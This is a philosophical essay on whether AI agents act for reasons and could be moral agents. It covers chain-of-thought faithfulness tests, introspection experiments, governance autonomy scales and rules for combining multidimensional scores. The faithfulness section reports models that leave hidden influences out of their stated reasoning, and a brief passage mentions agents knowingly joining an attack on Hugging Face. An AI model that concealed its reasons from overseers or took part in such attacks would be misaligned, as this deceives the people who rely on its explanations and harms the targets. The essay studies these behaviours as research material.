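A model's written reasoning would be excellent evidence if it reliably showed what influenced the model's answers. Researchers test this by planting a consideration in the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues that influenced models' answers to exam questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning DeepSeek model. They also found evidence that training a model with reward models, which score its answers, makes its explanations less faithful.

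Young repeated this kind of test on a larger scale, looking only at cases in which a model had switched to the answer the hint suggested. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 such cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

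| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| the model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| a Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| hidden tags list this as the correct answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| the automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

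The two figures for the professor differ so much largely because the methods count different things. The second method accepts any mention of the professor's view, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on it. A model that writes "the professor says B, but let me work it out" and then arrives at B has mentioned the professor's view without saying that it influenced the answer. The same distinction matters in the case of the man and his cheque, and automated judges don't yet agree on how to draw it.

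Young also found, using a rough keyword count, that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. He suggests that they recognise the influence and suppress it. That may be true, but the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, so many may have left out the hint just to be brief.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* takes issue with the test itself.

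This 2025 paper argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. For example, a student who hears a friend say "it's C" may look harder at C, find a sound argument for it and write down only that argument. The friend influenced her, but the argument may still be why she chose C.

People also overlook what influences them. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson reported that shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None mentioned the stockings' position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. We don't conclude from this that the shoppers never act for reasons. An unfaithful explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model has no reasons, but it means we can't assume a model's explanations are accurate when we score it.

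### Looking inward

Reflecting on a reason requires some access to it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments that Anthropic ran in 2025 to test whether its models could report their own internal states. Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity as it prepared to talk about a word such as "bread", then subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern that stood for bread. He added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

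At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It had to report the injection before using the word, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey also injected concepts while the model answered unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found that this didn't make it more likely to say yes. Most trials failed, including one in which "ocean" was injected and the model denied detecting anything, then added that the ocean remained calm.

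*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports the same ability in open-weight models and suggests that ordinary tests understate it. Google's Gemma3-27B detected 10.8% of injections at one setting. When the researchers disabled the internal direction behind its refusals, the detection rate rose to 63.8% and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The version without later training couldn't do the task, since it reported noticing a thought about 40% of the time whether or not one had been injected.

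*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that a model may detect something unusual without identifying it, and some other results fit this view. Lindsey found that strong random patterns, which stand for nothing in particular, triggered detection in 9 of 100 trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* finds that detecting a concept and naming it depend on largely different parts of the network. The difference matters for acting for reasons because a man who notices only that he is in a bad mood can't yet judge whether the mood is a good reason to shout at his son.

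Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on the question of reasons. He inserted the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's side of a conversation where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. But when he also injected the activity pattern for "bread" into the model's processing before the word appeared, it accepted the word as intended. The model was evidently using its earlier internal state to judge whether the word was its own.

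The trick also shows how easily that judgement goes wrong, though people can be fooled in a similar way. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants missed most of the swaps and often explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

None of these experiments tests whether a model can examine a *motive* and revise it. Researchers could inject a preference for one supplier while an agent compares bids, then see whether it detects the bias and corrects its choice. Claude Opus 4.1 is no longer a leading model, so its 20% success rate may understate what current models can do.

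### Keshet on sampling and commitment

Keshet thinks no such experiment could succeed with systems of this kind. He argues that responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. Such an agent needs states that are about something for the agent itself, and it must be able to take its actions as its own. Keshet likens language models to a thermometer. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is faulty, but it isn't wrong in the way a person is when she mistakenly thinks there is a dog in the yard, because its reading means something only to the people who use it.

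As part of his case, Keshet rightly argues that sampling isn't choosing, because randomness doesn't make anyone the author of an act. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software usually picks one partly at random. This may look like choosing because the same prompt can lead to different answers.

Randomness in how a system chooses tokens doesn't show that it lacks reasons. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between two good job offers can still have excellent reasons for taking the job they end up with. Developers can also remove the randomness without changing the model, by setting the software always to take the most probable token. Whether the model has reasons doesn't depend on adding or removing a little randomness.

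He claims more generally that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern the output. A sceptic could describe brains in much the same way. Neurons receive signals and pass them on, partly at random, because nerve endings often fail to release their chemical messenger. No single neuron weighs a reason or commits itself to anything. If a complete description at that level ruled out acting for reasons, it would rule it out for people too.

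Keshet avoids this conclusion by allowing that a physical system can have states with meaning of their own. But then he can't disqualify a language model just for being a mechanism, and he needs to identify something that brains have and models lack.

The way current models are trained may count against the view that they act for reasons. Keshet points out that they learn to predict the next token, which rewards them for capturing statistical regularities, not for understanding. But evolution rewarded reproduction rather than understanding, and human brains came to understand things anyway. Keshet also writes that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of the first stage, but Barandiaran and Almendros explain that developers then reward models for the quality of the reasoning they generate, which requires sampling.

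Another candidate is contact with the world. Keshet follows John Searle, who argued in 1980 that a man could follow rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding any Chinese. Barandiaran and Almendros also deny that language models are agents, but they doubt that Searle's intuition is reliable for systems as large as modern ones. They estimate that a person would need about 500 million years to do by hand the calculations GPT-3 needs to summarise a short essay. Agents also have more contact with the world than a model trained only on text. When a coding agent runs a test, the result comes back as text, but it depends on what the program does.

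Commitment is the most promising difference. Keshet says that a model may assert that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. This is too strong, since a model that sees both statements can try to reconcile them. The bread experiment also counts against his claim that nothing in a model's processing involves self-reference. But he is right that there is little evidence of a model treating its own earlier conclusion as binding. Many of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face recognised that it was wrong and took part anyway. People also do things they recognise as wrong, but they can keep a promise years later because they made it.

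### An automaton without agency

For Barandiaran and Almendros, the problem starts before reasons come into it. They set three conditions for agency, which they illustrate with a bacterium swimming towards sugar:

- Individuality: the bacterium produces its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.
- Normativity: because it has to keep itself going, sugar is good for it and poison is bad.
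- Interactional asymmetry: it is the source of its own movement, and doesn't merely drift with the current.

A language model fails the first condition because people build and maintain it, and the second because its standards come from training. It partly fails the third because it reacts to prompts, although Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a scaffold can make it less passive. They conclude that a language model is an automaton, able to carry out long sequences of operations without help but unable to define its own identity or norms.

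This argument doesn't rest on mechanism, so it doesn't count against human brains, which belong to living bodies that maintain themselves. Barandiaran and Almendros add that people maintain a second identity, made of habits that their actions reinforce. The verdict depends on which theory of mind one accepts. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that language models would comfortably count as agents on a rival theory that treats thinking as information processing.

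Acting for reasons probably does not require self-maintenance, though. A woman on a ventilator who refuses another operation because she would rather die at home is clearly acting for a reason, even though machines and nurses keep her alive and her decision will shorten her life. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that her reason comes from the person she has become over a lifetime. That seems right, but it makes a lasting character more important than metabolism. An AI agent could in principle have such a character if what it did changed what it later cared about. Current agents have very little of this kind of character because their weights normally stay fixed while they work.

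### The score

Current agents probably meet Butlin's standard in many tasks, because they often choose actions based on the likely consequences. A moderate score is fair, but a high one would require devaluation tests on agents to rule out habit and imitation.

Dung's standard for acting for reasons requires both beliefs and reflection. The evidence supports a moderate score for beliefs but a low one for reflection, so the overall score is low. Models can sometimes detect changes in their own internal states and often acknowledge what influenced them, but researchers have yet to show that an agent can identify the reason it is acting on, reject it and act differently. The overall score is also the least certain in the profile. Dung allows that there may be a simpler way for a system to own its reasons, and if there is, current agents might already deserve a higher score.

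## Can classifications made for governance serve as evidence of moral agency?

Current agents score low on acting for reasons, the dimension closest to moral agency. They score fairly high on the scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made for regulators, with ratings up to A.4 for autonomy and GC.4 for goal complexity. A high rating on that scale does not necessarily mean a large step towards moral agency, even though philosophers also mention autonomy and complex goals when they describe moral agents.

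### The inference, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. A moral agent has to be autonomous and able to pursue complex goals.
2. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework measures autonomy and goal complexity.
3. The autonomy and goal complexity it measures are the same capacities that a moral agent needs.
4. The framework rates a certain AI agent high on both.
5. So that AI agent has much of what moral agency requires.

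Premise 1 is plausible, because it is hard to blame a being that can't direct its own conduct or weigh one aim against another. Premise 2 is true if we use the words as the framework does, and premise 4 is true of some agents. Premise 3 is the weak one. A system is rated A.4 for working without its principal in certain circumstances, whereas a moral agent needs some self-governance. The argument therefore relies on a change of meaning, as it would if we concluded that a reliable car has part of what makes a good witness because good witnesses have to be reliable.

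Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scores show that inferring moral agency from governance classifications can go badly wrong. Waymo's self-driving car scores higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on autonomy and equals it on goal complexity. But the car cannot even consider whether cutting off a cyclist is unfair, so these scores don't mean it has more of what moral agency requires. Low ratings are just as misleading, since a prisoner with hardly any operational autonomy can still decide whether to betray his cellmate.

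Few writers state the whole argument, but some come close. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) discusses agents that test computer systems by attacking them. It gives two traditional conditions for moral responsibility, freedom from coercion and an understanding of one's intentions and their consequences. It then raises the question of whether these agents have the freedom that responsibility requires, because they select targets independently. The question is fair, but selecting targets is little evidence that they have this freedom, since a spam filter also selects which messages to block without human approval. Even an agent that had the freedom might not meet the second condition, because it might not understand what it was doing.

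*Artificial Intelligence as a Moral Agent* goes further, proposing to refine Moor's ladder of ethical machines using a system's complexity, the autonomy people have delegated to it and the predictability of its behaviour. It argues that no existing classification tracks all three. These variables are sensible for identifying where nobody has clearly taken responsibility for a system. But Moor's upper steps depend on whether a machine can act from ethical principles, and a system could be complex, unsupervised and unpredictable without having any ethical principles.

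A more careful version appears in *Black Box Deployed* (2025), which includes "functional autonomy" among its criteria for artificial moral agents. It distinguishes this from Kant's autonomy and warns against "mistaking action for agency". The criterion concerns moral tasks, such as maintaining ethical objectives in new situations without constant oversight, so a high rating for driving or coding alone would not meet it.

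### What the frameworks were made to track

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to help regulators match safeguards to risks. Their account of agency doesn't require humanlike mental states, and they contrast it with three philosophical views. One ties agency to intentional action, another allows it without prior intention, and the third emphasises reflection on one's own desires. They link risk to causal power, which is the scope of what an agent can do in domains that matter, and call efficacy a "loose proxy" for that power.

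They don't consider full autonomy (A.5), the top of the scale, a desirable goal, because the principal loses control at that level. They make an exception for systems whose effects are contained, whose capabilities are limited and which reliably do what people want. Parents, by contrast, usually hope their children will come to govern themselves.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade systems by how much control people hand over. At the lowest level, a program prints what the model writes. At higher levels, the model chooses which tool to use and then whether to continue, and at the highest it writes and runs new code. They argue that the risks to people grow as users give up control. But they doubt that AI agents have genuine agency, because nobody has shown that these systems have the beliefs and desires that philosophers use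 to explain action. On their view, a system could reach the highest "agentic level" without being an agent in the philosophical sense.

Bent grades "agenticness" because the word "agency" has moral associations, but the two ideas are hard to keep apart. Following the ethicist Virginia Dignum, Bent writes that more autonomy must come with more ethical responsibility. This makes better sense as a demand on the people who build and use the system, but a reader could take it to mean that the system itself becomes responsible. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which also rates agents for autonomy, avoids this ambiguity by stating that it makes no claims about moral agency and that "responsibility" means the accountability of people and institutions.

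Dung, who did not design his scale for regulators, also sets moral agency aside. He suggests two other ethical uses for his profiles, which depend on different dimensions. He would judge whether an AI system might seize power by looking at its goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy and planning, but he is unsure whether acting for reasons is relevant. He thinks acting for reasons might decide whether others owe the system moral concern for its own sake, because a being that endorses its interests may care about them in a way that matters morally.

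### A defence from medicine

These disclaimers don't settle whether the classifications can be evidence of moral agency, because a record can be evidence of something its makers never considered. A receipt printed for a shop's accounts, for example, can also support a suspect's alibi.

Medicine offers a closer comparison. Doctors screen for dementia with the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test in which patients give the date, remember three words and count backwards from 100 in sevens, among other tasks. Although it isn't a legal test, a low score can help a court decide whether a patient is able to make his own medical decisions. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires that a person be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. The score is relevant because the test and the law both depend on memory. A patient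 who forgets three words within minutes may well have trouble retaining what a surgeon tells him. But the score doesn't decide the case, since he might forget the words and still remember that the operation could kill him.

A defender of reuse can likewise argue that if high goal complexity and moral deliberation in AI agents depend partly on the same capacity, a score for one is some evidence of the other, whatever the score was designed for. This defence fits what *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) calls the accommodating view of moral agency. On that view, a machine could in principle have the necessary rationality, interactivity and normative judgement if its functional organisation were complex enough.

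The defence is sound for scores like the memory test, but not every medical score works that way. Hospitals also rate patients for their risk of falling, which helps nurses decide how closely to watch them. On the Morse Fall Scale, a patient gets 20 points for being on an intravenous drip and 15 for overestimating what she can safely do. Her total would be poor evidence of whether she could make a valid will, because only the 15 points relate to her judgement, and the drip adds more than that.

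Governance ratings are more like the fall scale. They combine a system's capabilities with where people have put it and what they let it do, because all of these affect how closely someone should watch it. We therefore have to ask separately, for each score in the profile, whether it would probably be higher if the system were a moral agent than if it were not.

### Which scores carry over

| Score | What raises it | Value as evidence of moral agency |
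|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | needing less input from a principal | very little |
| Agentic level (Mitchell and colleagues) | receiving more control from people | very little |
| Goal complexity (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | dividing, ordering and balancing goals | some |
| Efficacy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | greater effects in more consequential places | none |
| Generality (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | handling a wider range of tasks | very little |
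| Temporal coherence (Bent) | keeping and using a record of the past | a little |
| Autonomy (Mirsky, the step from L2 to L3) | recognising when to hand over to a person | some |

Autonomy ratings are poor evidence of moral agency because developers can change them without changing the model. They are more useful as evidence of which people are responsible for what an agent does. If an engineer had to approve the command that wiped a company's database, she shares responsibility for it. If the agent could run the command without approval, an investigator should ask who allowed that.

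Goal complexity is better evidence of moral agency. A hospital manager with one intensive-care bed and three patients has to balance several aims to choose well, and a system that could hold only one aim at a time could hardly deliberate about such a case. But moral deliberation also involves asking whether the aims are worth pursuing. Waymo's car balances safety, speed and comfort but doesn't evaluate whether comfort should count. A high score for goal complexity is therefore evidence of an ability that moral agents need but that other systems can also have.

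Efficacy matters a great deal to a regulator, but it has no bearing on whether something is a moral agent. A flood can destroy a town without doing wrong. Conversely, if a woman with locked-in syndrome blinks out a lie about her nephew to get him disinherited, she has clearly wronged him, even though she has no efficacy on Dung's scale because other people have to write down the lie and act on it.

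Formosa and colleagues require a moral agent to deliberate in a varied range of new moral cases, and generality across other tasks doesn't show that a system can do this. A system that could do tax returns, translate French and play chess might still fail to notice cruelty. With language models, breadth can even make it harder to find a moral agent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. If a model argues equally well for honesty and for fraud, its range doesn't show which it would stand by.

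Temporal coherence is relevant to moral agency because nobody can keep a promise without some record of having made it. But Bent gives an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner an intermediate score for temporal coherence because it stores maps and its cleaning history, so that score requires far less than keeping a promise does.

The most promising case comes from a scale Mirsky proposed in 2025, with levels from L0 to L5. An L2 agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks alone, and an L3 agent can also recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand control to a person. *Agents of Chaos* places the agents it studied at L2, because they could send emails, run commands and manage files but couldn't reliably tell when to defer to their owners.

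Knowing one's limits affects blame. We blame a junior doctor who attempts an operation she knows is beyond her more than one who had no way of knowing. An L3 rating would therefore be some evidence of moral agency, but weak evidence if the agent handed over control only because its programmers had set a rule such as "stop after three errors".

### What people stand to gain from a rating

Even a relevant score is weaker evidence if the people who assign it have other reasons to make it high or low. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, an A.1 agent may need only an occasional review, while an A.4 agent may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. A regulator who can't decide between A.3 and A.4 has good reason to choose A.4, because unnecessary monitoring usually does less harm than a disaster that nobody was watching for. A score chosen as a precaution doesn't prove that the agent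 belongs at that level.

A company may want a lower rating from its regulator and a more impressive description for its customers. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) asks whether talk of agency in language-model systems is just a convenient metaphor encouraged by marketing and user interface design. These incentives are a reason to ask who assigned a rating and what depended on it, though they don't prove that anyone distorted it.

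Raters can also disagree when they have nothing to gain from the result. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026) used two language models to label papers on agentic AI for social good. Their agreement on the level of autonomy had a kappa of only 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement probably arose because the papers were vague about where the system's authority ended and a person's began.

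The word "agent" can also affect who gets the blame. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, argues that treating functional independence as moral agency gives people a way to deflect responsibility. This may work, because people sometimes do perceive moral agency in machines. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) examined 36 studies and found that human-like behaviour, among other things, can lead to this perception. The review counts blaming a machine as one possible sign of it. Because the review concerns what people perceive, it is not evidence that the machines deserve the blame.

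Blame can also fall on whoever is nearest. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they only partly control, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The charge had some basis, since she had been streaming a television show on her phone, but she had not designed the car or decided how to test it.

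The risk of blame-shifting is a good reason to be careful with labels, but AI agents could still be moral agents even if saying so is convenient for companies. Their being moral agents wouldn't excuse the companies, because one party's responsibility doesn't have to reduce another's. A manager who orders her accountant to falsify the books is no less guilty because the accountant is also a moral agent.

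Lawmakers can assign responsibility for what an AI agent does without settling whether it is a moral agent. Courts have long fined companies for pollution without deciding whether a company can act for moral reasons. Raji and Bashir describe a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues to treat AI agents as "legal actors", which would have legal duties without being legal persons. Hughes and colleagues would grant AI agents limited legal personhood, so that they could make contracts and take on legal responsibility. Lior objects that the developer or maker should be responsible for the damage. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, released in January 2026, also holds humans accountable. None of these positions depends on whether an AI agent can act for moral reasons.

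## How do scores on separate dimensions combine into one verdict?

Two people can agree on a system's score on every dimension and still disagree about whether it is a moral agent. For example, both may think that a coding agent plans fairly well but is bad at reflecting on its reasons, while only one thinks that the good planning makes up for the poor reflection. They are using different rules for combining scores, and each rule needs its own justification.

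The table puts four cases on Dung's five dimensions. The numbers stand for the levels none (0), low (1), moderate (2) and high (3).

| Dimension | Plain chatbot | Long-running coding agent | Cat | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Efficacy | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Planning | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Acting for reasons | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The coding agent here runs in a loop and can change a live website without approval. Its efficacy would be lower if it had less access. The chatbot has no tools and waits for prompts, but Dung still credits sufficiently complex language models with a goal, because the best way to predict them is to suppose they aim at accurate text prediction. The chatbot scores the same as the coding agent for acting for reasons because most of the evidence on that dimension comes from models without scaffolds.

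The cat's top score for goal-directedness is partly a guess based on rats and mice, which often stop working for a food that has lost its value. Its zero for acting for reasons is also uncertain, because Dung thinks intelligent animals may have a little of this capacity.

Current agents score low on self-governance, but it has no row of its own because it overlaps heavily with the reflection needed to act for reasons. A separate row would count the same weakness twice.

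### Dung's two rules

Dung has a rule for comparing two systems and a rule for deciding whether something is an agent at all. Written as a formula, the comparison rule is that system A has more agency than system B if

aᵢ ≥ bᵢ on every dimension, and aᵢ > bᵢ on at least one,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are their scores on dimension i. The adult human therefore has more agency than the other three, and the coding agent has more than the chatbot. The rule doesn't rank the coding agent against the cat, since each is ahead on some dimensions. It doesn't rank the cat against the chatbot either, but only because of the cat's uncertain zero. If the cat scored 1 for acting for reasons, it would have more agency than the chatbot.

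Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss the same kind of rule for concepts such as democracy and welfare. They borrow from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking, and treat each dimension as a voter. The rule ranks A above B overall if A ranks above B on at least one dimension and B ranks above A on none. Hedden and Nebel find this highly compelling, but they doubt that the pairs it leaves unranked are incomparable, because they are sympathetic to the orthodox view that any two things can be compared overall.

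The other rule, from Dung, is that something is not an agent if it falls below the minimal level on all five dimensions. Because he makes minimal goal-directedness a condition for scoring on the other four, testing for it is enough to apply the rule.

These rules give agency an entry condition and a partial ranking. They don't determine how much agency a *moral* agent needs, so we also need some kind of threshold.

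### Adding up the scores

Under an additive rule, a system passes if

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ + w₅s₅ ≥ T,

where each s is a score, each w is the weight of that dimension, and T is the threshold. Suppose that every weight is 1 and the threshold is 10, the total for a moderate score on everything. The adult human gets 15, the cat 10, the coding agent 9 and the chatbot 3.

The cat passes, so by this rule it is a moral agent. The coding agent misses by one point, but it would pass if somebody connected it to warehouse robots and it ran them successfully without supervision, because its efficacy would rise to 3. Neither result is believable, because a cat that kills a robin has done nothing wrong, and connecting a program to robots doesn't make it better at telling right from wrong.

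The best argument for adding scores is that strengths sometimes make up for weaknesses. A man with a terrible memory can keep his promises by writing them down. But the notes help because they serve the same function as memory, and an unrelated strength would not help him. A defender of the additive rule has to show that the dimensions can substitute for one another in this way, and it is hard to see how efficacy could substitute for acting for reasons.

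Different weights can give the right verdict on the cat. If acting for reasons has a weight of 3 and the threshold is 15, the cat still scores 10 and fails, while the adult human scores 21. The other four dimensions can contribute at most 12, so nothing passes without some capacity to act for reasons. A heavy enough weight therefore makes a dimension a necessary condition for passing, and anyone who defends that weight has to argue that the dimension is necessary.

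### Why the totals can mislead

Adding scores also makes sense only if the numbers measure amounts, but Dung's levels are ordinal, so their numbers show only their order. Suppose a scale has levels 1, 2 and 4, and two systems have the profiles (4,1) and (2,2). Their totals are 5 and 4. Labeling the same levels 1, 3 and 4 would be equally valid, since it keeps them in order. The profiles would then be (4,1) and (3,3), with totals of 5 and 6, so the second system would rank higher even though neither system had changed.

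The same thing happens in the table if we relabel none, low, moderate and high as 0, 1, 4 and 5. The coding agent then gets 17 and the cat 16, so they swap places. If the threshold is still a moderate score on everything, which now adds up to 20, the cat no longer counts as a moral agent, even though only the labels have changed.

*On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal Nor Interval* gives the example of a thermoscope, an instrument that shows which of two places is hotter but not by how much. Under rules that go back to Stevens in 1946, researchers may not average its readings. An interval scale such as Celsius allows averages because the sizes of differences on it are meaningful. A ratio scale such as mass also has a true zero, so one thing can be twice as heavy as another.

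To add a planning score to an efficacy score, researchers would need to know how much planning is worth a given amount of efficacy. Measuring each dimension better wouldn't tell them this. If they timed planning in hours, switching to minutes would multiply its contribution to the total by 60 unless they also changed its weight.

Hedden and Nebel describe two options when some dimensions have richer scales than others. One is to "dumb down" the richer scales by keeping only the order, as the table does with planning, where an agent whose time horizon grew from 4 hours to 16 could stay at 2. The other is to "smart up" the poorer scales by deriving numbers from ranks. For example, a Borda score gives a system one point on each dimension for every other system it beats.

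Among the four cases in the table, the coding agent and the cat both have a Borda score of 6. Suppose we add a bacterium with low goal-directedness and autonomy, high efficacy, and nothing on the other two dimensions. The coding agent ranks above it on four dimensions and the cat ranks above it on three, so the agent now leads 10 to 9. It seems absurd that adding a bacterium to the comparison could determine whether a cat has more agency than a coding agent.

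Some such oddity is hard to avoid. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, adapt a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. With at least three things to rank, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It uses only the order of the scores on each dimension, and doesn't compare levels across dimensions.
- It ranks everything, without gaps or circles.
- It works for any pattern of scores.
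- Anything that is higher on every dimension ranks higher overall.
- The ranking of two things depends only on their own scores.
- No single dimension always decides.

The additive rule violates the first condition, Dung's comparison rule violates the second, and the Borda score violates the fifth. Hedden and Nebel discuss a similar theorem, by Anna Khmelnitskaya, for dimensions with different types of scale. They think it relies on too restrictive an idea of how measurement limits the ways of combining scores, so they don't conclude that overall comparisons are impossible. But anyone who wants a total still has to say which condition to give up, and why.

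A yes-or-no verdict on moral agency asks for less than a full ranking, because nobody has to rank two systems that both pass.

### Requiring a minimum on every dimension

Under a conjunctive rule, a system passes if

sᵢ ≥ mᵢ on every dimension,

where mᵢ is the minimum for dimension i. If every minimum is moderate, the adult human passes and the other three fail. The coding agent fails only on acting for reasons. If that one minimum were low, it would pass.

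Relabelling the scores doesn't change the verdict under this rule, as long as the minimums are relabelled in the same way. A cat's efficacy also can't make up for its inability to reflect.

A conjunctive rule, which requires a minimum score on every dimension, is closely related to Dung's comparison rule. D'Ambrosio and Hedden suggest that we call someone athletic if they are at least as athletic as a standard that depends on the context. If we choose a standard moral agent in the same way and use Dung's rule to decide whether others have at least as much agency, we get a conjunctive rule with the standard agent's scores as the minimums. The verdict then depends on which agent we choose as the standard.

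An able-bodied adult would be a bad reference case for the conjunctive rule, which requires a sufficient score on every dimension. In 1995 a stroke left the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby with locked-in syndrome. He dictated a memoir by blinking one eye while an assistant recited the alphabet. He would fail the rule because he lacked efficacy on Dung's scale, but he was plainly a moral agent.

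It is simpler to drop efficacy from the list than to lower its minimum until blinking out a message is enough. The chatbot also produces messages for people to act on, so it would meet that lower minimum too, and the condition would exclude almost nothing.

Planning is also a doubtful condition. A man with severe amnesia may be unable to plan the week ahead and still know that he shouldn't hit his nurse. A conjunctive rule needs an argument that each condition is necessary and another for where its minimum should be set, because one unnecessary condition is enough to exclude real people.

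### A conjunctive rule for companies and AI

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit worked out such a rule for organised groups in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, builds on it and sets three conditions for being fit to be held responsible:

- Moral agency: the entity is an intentional agent that can judge its choices as right or wrong and act on those judgements.
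- Relevant information: it has the information it needs to make those judgements, or could reasonably get it.
- Free choice: it has the freedom and control it needs to choose.

He treats each condition as necessary and the three together as sufficient. A dog may be an intentional agent, but it can't judge its choices as right or wrong, so it is not a moral agent. The other two conditions can vary from one choice to the next. A nurse who gives a patient poison from a bottle someone else mislabelled is still a moral agent, but she isn't responsible for the poisoning if she had no way of knowing. Responsibility for a particular act therefore requires more than minimal moral agency, which corresponds most closely to the first condition.

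List's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987 after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Almost 200 people died. An inquiry found the company sloppy from top to bottom, but nobody's legal responsibility seemed to match the harm. The company had relevant information, because captains had asked for warning lights to show whether the doors were shut, and it had the power to install them. The remaining question is whether it could judge its own conduct and act on that judgement. List thinks well-organised companies can, because they have procedures for reaching such judgements as a body.

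List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that an organisation's ability to respond to moral reasons matters, however the organisation produces it. This is a reply to the objection that a company responds to moral reasons only because its members do. It seems right for a company, but an AI system has no members whose moral judgement it could draw on, so it would need another way to produce the ability.

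List applies the same three conditions to AI. He sees no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't meet them, though in 2021 he thought that existing systems did not. Developers could program moral rules into a system or train it on examples of moral decisions. He expects rules to be easier to check in advance, and training to come closer to human judgement if there are enough examples.

He avoids arguing that AI systems must be responsible because otherwise nobody would be. A hurricane can do enormous damage that is no person's fault, but that doesn't make the hurricane responsible. A conjunctive rule guards against this mistake because the system must meet every condition, whether or not anyone else is responsible.

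Critics have attacked both List's three conditions and how he uses them. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* argues that robots can't have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires, because they are engineered. If so, no improvement in their other abilities would make them responsible. But a system's origin seems less important than whether it can now question what its makers gave it, just as people can question the values they were brought up with. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects to List's proposal that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes work only if the system, or a legal representative, is fit to be held responsible. It considers a requirement for "moral" AI too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. The three conditions could be correct even if this objection to the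 policy succeeds.

The free-choice condition faces a different challenge, from cases like those Frankfurt described in 1969. In a case of this kind, a man decides to shoot his neighbour, and a scientist who has secretly wired his brain would have made him do it if he had hesitated. He never hesitates, so the scientist does nothing. The man couldn't have avoided the shooting, but he seems responsible for it. List acknowledges the argument and assumes that some qualified version of the condition will survive.

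His rule gets both of the hard cases right. The cat fails because it can't make moral judgements. Bauby passes because he could choose between telling the truth and lying, and the rule doesn't require him to act without help. The earlier conjunctive rule went wrong because it included efficacy, not because it required every condition.

### Counting how many dimensions a system passes

A cluster rule requires enough items from a list but no particular one. A system passes if

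the number of dimensions with sᵢ ≥ mᵢ is at least k.

Chai and Railton reason roughly this way about agency in general. They count even a sponge larva as an agent, partly because it has several of their seven capacities.

If the minimum on each dimension is moderate, the adult human passes on five, the coding agent on four, the cat on three and the chatbot on none. If passing on four is enough for moral agency, the cat fails and Bauby passes, since he lacks only efficacy. The rule's main attraction is that it tolerates one missing ability. People can lose almost any single ability through illness or injury, and we don't usually stop treating them as moral agents.

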